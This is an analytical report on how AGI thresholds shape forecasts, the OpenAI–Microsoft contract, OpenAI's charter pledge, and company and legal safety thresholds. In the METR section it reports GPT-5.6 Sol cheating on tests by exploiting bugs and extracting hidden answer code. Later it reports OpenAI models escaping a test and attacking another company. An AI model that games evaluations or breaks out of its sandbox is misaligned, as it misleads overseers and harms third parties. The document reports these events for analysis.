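| Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
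| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

Definitions explain some of these differences. Erdil's two answers are compatible because an intelligence explosion is only one possible route to full automation, and a 20% chance of an early explosion is too low to rule out a median of 2040.

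But definitions can't explain why Patel's date is at least 17 years earlier than the dates from the institute's panel. Patel's bar is the best expert in a field, which is higher than the panel's 90th percentile, so Patel's date should be later. The panel's median dates also assume that the milestone comes by 2100, and they would be even later without that assumption. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

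The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The group is calling for a pause, which would make its forecasts impossible to test rather than prove them wrong.

New evidence can also change a forecast quickly. The group's biggest single reason for its November revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. But METR's estimate had a wide range, and a similar calculation shows that the factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 2. At the lower end, the group would have had far less reason to revise its forecast.

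Forecasts may also refer to different stages of the same change. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to use electricity, they took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive. The delay for AI could be much shorter, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

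### How time horizons work

To estimate how changing the threshold changes the forecast date, forecasters need a measure of AI ability that rises at a fairly steady rate. The most widely used is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long they take, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

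AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. The AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

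The professionals also start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee. Someone who knew it well would usually finish sooner. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

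### From a threshold to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the time between two thresholds is

doubling time × log₂(higher horizon / lower horizon)

Suppose one person calls a system AGI when it can do tasks that take a person a working day, and another waits until it can do tasks that take a working month. A working month (167 hours) is about 21 times as long as a working day (8 hours), which is 4.4 doublings. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the second person's date will be about 18 months later than the first's, even if they agree on every fact about AI progress. If it doubles every seven months, the gap will be about 31 months.

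The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If those figures are right, then by the same formula AI would need 13 to 24 months of progress to do at 80% reliability what it can already do at 50%. This assumes the two horizons grow at about the same rate, as METR says they have so far.

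Higher reliability is much harder to reach. METR fits a logistic curve, in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. A 50% success rate is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. For tasks of a given length, going from 50% to 99% therefore takes about 3.3 times as many doublings of the task length a model can handle as going from 50% to 80%.

| Change of threshold | Doublings needed | Delay at four months per doubling | Delay at seven months per doubling |
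|---|---|---|---|
| From a working day to a working month | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| From 50% to 80% reliability | 3.4 | 13 months | 24 months |
| From 50% to 99% reliability | 11.1 | 45 months | 78 months |

On this curve, Astra's 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds. That number should not be taken literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the calculation shows how someone who requires a 99% success rate could reasonably expect AGI years later than someone who accepts 50%.

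In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that he now thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of one year on METR's test to reach this milestone, instead of three years. That difference is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. His definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same, but he changed his mind about which score corresponds to it after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The rest of the shift came mainly from faster progress, including a reduction in his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

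### Where the extrapolation fails

The formula is reliable only if the doubling time stays constant. Starting from Astra's 70 minutes, an 80% horizon of one working year is 10.7 doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in spring 2030, well after November 2027, the date Kokotajlo gave in August. Forecasts as early as his rely on other evidence, or on doublings that get faster as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues say that people strongly disagree about how much faster the doublings should get, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. They also point out that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. A company's engineers do more than long, separate tasks, so an AI might do every such task and still not replace them.

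Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has units like this. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may be a much smaller improvement than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, or a larger one. A steady trend in horizons therefore doesn't prove that ability is rising steadily. This doesn't matter if the forecast is only about the horizon, but it matters a great deal if the horizon is used to predict when AI will reach AGI.

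The measurements also become less reliable as AI improves. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too easy for the best models. Cheating also distorts the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that Sol's horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and counted such attempts. Counting a successful cheat as a success overstates the model's ability to do the work, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

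METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so on this comparison AI's performance on real research work is 20 to 35 months behind its performance on the tests. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the actual delay longer.

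The comparison is rough because the projections estimate METR horizons from other benchmark scores, and OpenAI's data covers only delegated tasks, which may get harder as researchers trust their agents more. Still, a bias of this kind would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a time horizon based on programming tasks may give too early a date for automating all of that research.

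### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can't build a track record if the meaning of "AGI" changes after they make their predictions. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. A common way to score this forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster gets a poor score of 0.49 if GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI and a good score of 0.09 if it doesn't.

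People can raise or lower the threshold after making a prediction. A forecaster whose date has passed might say that they meant "true" AGI, and a company that promised AGI might apply the name to whatever it has built. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. According to Huxiu, Brockman told reporters at the launch that AGI had become more of a concept connected with the company's mission and spirit. A prediction about AGI in that sense can't be proved wrong, because it sets no threshold to test.

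Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Huxiu reports that he expects it between the end of 2026 and early 2027. His supporters will be able to cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and his critics the office tasks on which the best models failed to meet Hong's standard for an employee. Unless they agree on a test, both sides can claim to have been right.

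Forecasts about solving a specific mathematical problem can be scored without deciding whether Claude is intelligent. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof found with Claude came 14 years before the deadline. Experts who said 81% get a Brier score of 0.04, and those who said 30% get 0.49. The wording still matters, because a question about winning the prize would remain open during the waiting period of at least two years that the rules require after a solution is published.

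A question can be resolved only if it specifies the test conditions as well as the score. A question about when AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have resolved in September if it allowed OpenAI's adapter, but not if it required the standard setup. The result must also be available. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. A question that relied on OpenAI to report this score would have had no answer at launch.

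A good question about AI and long projects might be whether, by the end of 2028, a publicly available system will complete at least 80 of 100 private tasks without human help. Each task would have taken professionals at least 40 hours, and the AI would have to cost no more than they did. Whoever writes the question would name an independent evaluator to choose the tasks and judge the work, and specify what happens if the evaluator closes or the tasks leak. Two people with opposite views of AGI could then agree on who had won a bet on the question, even though passing the test would not make a system AGI.

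The Metaculus questions do most of this, but they also accept a credible statement from developers that their system meets the conditions. This is practical, since people may not bother to run an old video game under the right conditions. It also means the date may depend partly on when a company wants to announce it.

Specific predictions are easier to score, but combining them still requires judgment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened, and concluded in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they preferred the lower figure. By August, with more data, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. Readers can tell from any of these figures that the scenario was too fast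 but not wildly wrong, which they could not have learned from a bare prediction of AGI in 2027.

### What to forecast if improvement starts below human level

AI can speed up its own development before it matches people overall, so the date of AGI may be too late to serve as a warning of rapid progress. A more useful forecast would give the date when AI first makes research 1.5 times, twice or ten times as fast, whether or not that AI counts as AGI.

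Such forecasts can also be proved wrong much sooner than a forecast for 2047, which is an advantage. Lifland and colleagues compared their August forecast of AI's effect on research with METR's estimate less than three months later, and changed their model's conclusions as a result.

In August, the group was already moving from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simple model subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the remainder would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

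The model's forecast date depends much less on the threshold than on the starting point. Raising the uplift required for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about three and a half months. But the date moves to 2030 if the uplift in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and is autumn 2027 if the uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported. Better measurements of how much AI helps today would therefore improve this forecast more than a better definition would.

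Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments watch for two signs that long timelines need revision: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second sign is hard to apply without specifying how to measure half. OpenAI's agents were already past the halfway mark in August by working time, but probably far below it by share of important ideas.

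## Contracts and pledges that depend on AGI being declared

A forecaster who leaves AGI undefined risks an argument about who was right, but OpenAI and Microsoft took a bigger risk by making contract rights depend on it. From 2019, Microsoft had rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. The companies did not replace the last published terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates until April 2026.

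### What a declaration would have ended

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In the same announcement, OpenAI described an AGI as able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human.

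The contract itself defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The public learned this only in 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. An AI that mastered mathematics, law, medicine and a dozen other fields could fit the announcement's description of AGI but not the contract's, because it could still be worse than people at most paid work.

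OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members in 2023, would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that an AGI system would be excluded from its "IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. It also could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

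These terms suited OpenAI's mission because investors could make money from ordinary AI products while the nonprofit kept control of a technology it expected to affect everyone. But the terms also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended. TechRepublic says the board had sole authority to decide, while the technology writer M.G. Siegler says it had to consult Microsoft. Siegler calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest either way.

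Microsoft probably accepted the clause for two reasons. Some of its executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company agreed because it was so far behind on AI in 2019, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism. Microsoft's managers also had little reason to think AGI was close, and if it seemed decades away, rights that lasted until AGI must have looked almost permanent. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough, according to internal emails published by GeekWire.

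### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test. They did not disclose it, but The Information described it in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

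The figure came from the terms of the investment, not from any theory of intelligence. According to California Insider's reporting on the Musk trial, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. From 2025, the target was to rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation. Before inflation, it would reach about $191 billion after four years. If the test for AGI used the rising figure, OpenAI's systems could have become more capable every year and still fallen further short of AGI.

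Profit is also a poor measure of general ability. An AI that could do every job might earn very little if several competitors sold equally good ones, while a narrow system for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion. The test was attractive because accountants can measure profit, but the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, but the company could still have used a sales forecast to argue that it already had a system capable of earning the full amount. The reported wording also set no period for earning the $100 billion, which is much easier to do over 20 years than over five.

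News reports disagree about how this test related to the board's power to declare AGI. The Information's wording makes the profits a necessary condition, TechRepublic describes them as an alternative to a declaration, and Futurism describes a separate status called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause was far weaker than OpenAI publicly described.

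By 2025, OpenAI's executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Journal's reporting. Futurism adds that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent alone would not have met the 2019 definition, since programming is only one occupation. If OpenAI had declared AGI on that basis, Microsoft could have sued, and a court would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

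### The expert panel and the fixed dates

The companies revised the agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. They published summaries both times, so it is possible to compare the terms that Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
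| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers | Access for other companies' software only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | All products, through any provider |

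Under the October terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built a system that met every definition of AGI but had not declared it, the existing terms would have continued.

The panel addressed the conflict of interest but left the definition vague. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* observed that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use, and Siegler asked who would be on it. The choice of members could have decided the result, because experts who agreed with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that the first capable language models were already AGI might have verified a declaration at once, while those who agreed with Gary Marcus might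 have refused for years.

The October revision also made a declaration less important. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. It could still lose its exclusivity, its revenue share and its rights to the methods OpenAI used to develop new models, but it would keep the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their architecture and the code that runs them.

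In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They did not give the definition, so readers could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026) all took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The companies did not say so directly, and their announcement does not mention AGI. The conclusion is safe for the payments and the exclusivity, because the new terms replace the AGI conditions on both. It is less certain for the research methods, because the companies did not say whether Microsoft's rights to them still end if a panel verifies AGI.

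Greg Brockman suggested in September that the AGI era had begun. His statement did not affect the payments, but a year earlier it would have been a more serious legal matter for Microsoft.

### Why both companies could prefer a date

OpenAI had more reason than Microsoft to want a low threshold for AGI. Transformer reports that Microsoft received roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and a verified declaration of AGI would have ended those payments. It would also have let OpenAI sell more freely through other cloud providers. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal.

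Microsoft had the opposite interest, because a high bar would have prolonged the payments it received and its exclusive rights. It had one small reason to want a low bar, which was that until AGI was declared, the October terms limited the computing power it could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. But the limits were well above the computing power used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably made little difference.

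A fixed end date protected each company from its worst outcome, but OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early and Microsoft gave up the chance to be paid for decades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's payments were $4 billion a year. Microsoft would have received $4 billion if a panel had verified AGI after one year, or $40 billion if verification had taken ten. With the fixed date, payments from April 2026 to the end of 2030 come to about $19 billion, or less if they reach the cap.

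OpenAI's choice is a little surprising, because a company certain that AGI was a year away would have had little reason to agree to nearly five years of payments. OpenAI may have valued the cap and the freedom to use other clouds more than an early end to the payments. It may also have doubted that a panel would agree that it had reached AGI, or wanted to avoid years in court.

Predictability was valuable to Microsoft too. About 70% of its AI revenue depends on OpenAI, according to *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), which takes the figure from Microsoft's filings. A company so dependent on one partner would not want a dispute about the meaning of intelligence to disrupt the partnership. Microsoft has also become less dependent on OpenAI for future technology. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger,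 2026) reports that the company is now trying to build superintelligence on its own.

The dates are much clearer than the clause, but they do not serve its original purpose. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for four more years. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have decided whether Microsoft could use it.

### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI, and it has no fixed date. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race in which nobody had time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project met three conditions:

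- It is "value-aligned", which the charter does not define.
- It is "safety-conscious", which the charter does not define either.
- It comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

OpenAI would work out the details case by case. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company now gives more prominence to other commitments. Altman (2026) neither repeats nor withdraws it in *Our principles*. He comes closest to repeating it when he says OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That would not require OpenAI to stop competing. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described Altman's five principles as the guide to its work.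 Altman also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, so the company should say if it no longer considers itself bound by the pledge.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This does not strictly contradict the charter, since competition could be useful for years and become dangerous only late in AGI development. But combining the efforts of two leading laboratories would concentrate power, so OpenAI now has a stated reason to hesitate before keeping its promise.

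### Whether an outsider could tell

An outsider would first need to know how likely a particular project was to build AGI within two years. Even for the industry as a whole, forecasters' dates differ by decades. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which campaigners wrote in 2025 to defend OpenAI's nonprofit safeguards, quotes Altman as saying that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Altman still holds this view in January 2027, he will think there is a better-than-even chance that somebody builds AGI within two years.

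That would not be enough to trigger the pledge, which applies to a particular project that is ahead of OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably say that the rival was not ahead. So the pledge is least clear in a close race, which is the situation it was written for. Outsiders also can't see the unreleased models that would show who was ahead.

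The conditions about values and safety are even harder to check. A rival's published safety framework and record of following it would be useful evidence, but the charter does not specify how much evidence is enough or who decides. If the decision fell to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, most of its directors would have a conflict of interest. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors in October 2026 were also on the board of the business that would have to stop competing. One of the other two was Paul Christiano, who joined in September.

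While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI had opposing incentives in how it defined AGI. A low bar would have freed it from Microsoft sooner, but would also have made it easier for a rival to come close to AGI and trigger the pledge. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI, so only the incentive to set a high bar for rivals remains.

If OpenAI stopped competing, the public would probably notice, because the company would have to withdraw products or stop developing new models. If it kept competing, nobody outside could tell whether it had broken its promise or had decided that no rival qualified. OpenAI could make the pledge easier to check by naming an independent group to estimate each leading project's chance of building AGI every six months, publishing the safety standards a rival must meet, and committing to explain its decision publicly whenever a rival's estimated chance passed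 50%.

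## Thresholds in safety frameworks, laws and proposed limits

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing depends on judgments about AGI that nobody outside the company can check. Companies and legislators mostly avoid the term in their rules for dangerous AI and base duties on narrower measures, such as how much a model speeds up AI research or how much computing power its developer used to train it.

### Company thresholds for AI research

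OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists abilities that could make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. All three frameworks include thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research-scientist agent or OpenAI making gains as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

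OpenAI runs automated tests first and investigates more closely if a model seems to be near a threshold. It does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI has not yet specified those safeguards for self-improvement, and promises to halt development at Critical until it has.

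In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 did not reach the High threshold in self-improvement. Its 2026 agents look much closer to it. Giving every researcher an assistant would double the size of a team, so researchers who valued the assistants as much as their colleagues would give up half of the enlarged team to keep them. In OpenAI's 2026 survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team to keep the best coding agents.

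*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never explains what would make a research scientist "superhuman", even though AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. In principle it covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic checks only AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly bring on the other dangers. There are two ways to cross the threshold:

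- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the change, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

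"Twice as fast" refers to progress in what AI can do. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains in a row, for an 81-fold gain overall.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, also has two levels. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The company tests models on research engineering tasks and sets an alert threshold below each level so it has time to prepare. At either level, the framework calls for tighter security and a documented argument that the model is safe, including before the company uses it internally on a large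 scale. In November 2025, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

None of these thresholds requires general ability. An AI could reach OpenAI's High level just by being a good engineering assistant, and the tests based on the pace of progress do not compare AI with people. Even the thresholds for full automation cover only one occupation.

### How close Anthropic is to its own threshold

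Anthropic has not judged any model to have crossed its threshold. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It later rated the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1 because the model was still well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers and engineers.

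That comparison with its staff addresses only the first way to cross the threshold. The second requires AI to double the pace of progress. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace with AI and would be progressing at 1.2 times that pace without it. By those estimates, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.67.

If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, Anthropic would cross the threshold at about 2.7 times its earlier pace. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 3, so Anthropic may already have met this part of the test. AI may also have helped Anthropic significantly during the earlier period, which would put its pace without AI below 1.2 times the earlier pace and bring Anthropic closer to the threshold. However, METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a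 whole.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it decided that the threshold should not count as crossed if other sources of progress run out and AI makes up the loss, keeping the overall pace the same. Its reason was that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. A laboratory could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold. This case would count under Todd's test, which is whether losing AI would slow the laboratory more than losing its researchers.

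### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much stronger promise in its first policy, from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could still deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

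Anthropic (2026) replaced this system on February 24, two weeks after publishing its judgment on Opus 4.6. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is that once AI can automate research, a developer should have a strong argument that neither well-resourced states nor its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe.

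Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Every company can use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic tries to address this problem with two conditional promises. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse.

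These promises cover the safest situations better than the most dangerous one, a close race against a careless rival, where neither applies. Anthropic could still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so, but its leaders at the time would decide.

Crossing the threshold still has some definite consequences. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed it, and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer the full report and let the reviewer publish an opinion. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The threshold now leads mainly to more scrutiny, whereas under the original policy it could have led to a stop.

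### Who decides that a model has crossed

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision that relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Each company therefore decides whether precautions it would have to pay for are necessary.

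People can agree on what happened in an AI incident and still disagree about whether it crossed a threshold, as a dispute over OpenAI's cybersecurity levels shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that Critical might require a more severe kind of security flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

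OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much easier standard to meet than proving that a model has it. A framework should specify which standard it requires, because tests of the best models often leave a wide range of capability levels possible.

### Computing power in the law

Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds that don't require judging a model's abilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and number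 of users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

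A thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would take the same time to perform 10^26.

Computing power has several advantages as a trigger. Developers can calculate it before training a model, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. Unlike a test score, it does not depend on how questions are worded, and regulators can check it against records of chips and electricity. It also spares most small companies and universities, because few can afford training runs large enough to reach the threshold.

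The main weakness of training compute as a measure is that better algorithms need less of it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, which is below both thresholds.

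If AI accelerates research on algorithms, compute thresholds will become outdated even sooner, and they will be least reliable when AI is improving itself fastest. With efficiency improving ninefold a year, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would drop from 10^26 to below 10^25 operations in about 13 months.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict, because as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it with models far less capable than the best. Both laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the European threshold, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to revise the state's definitions.

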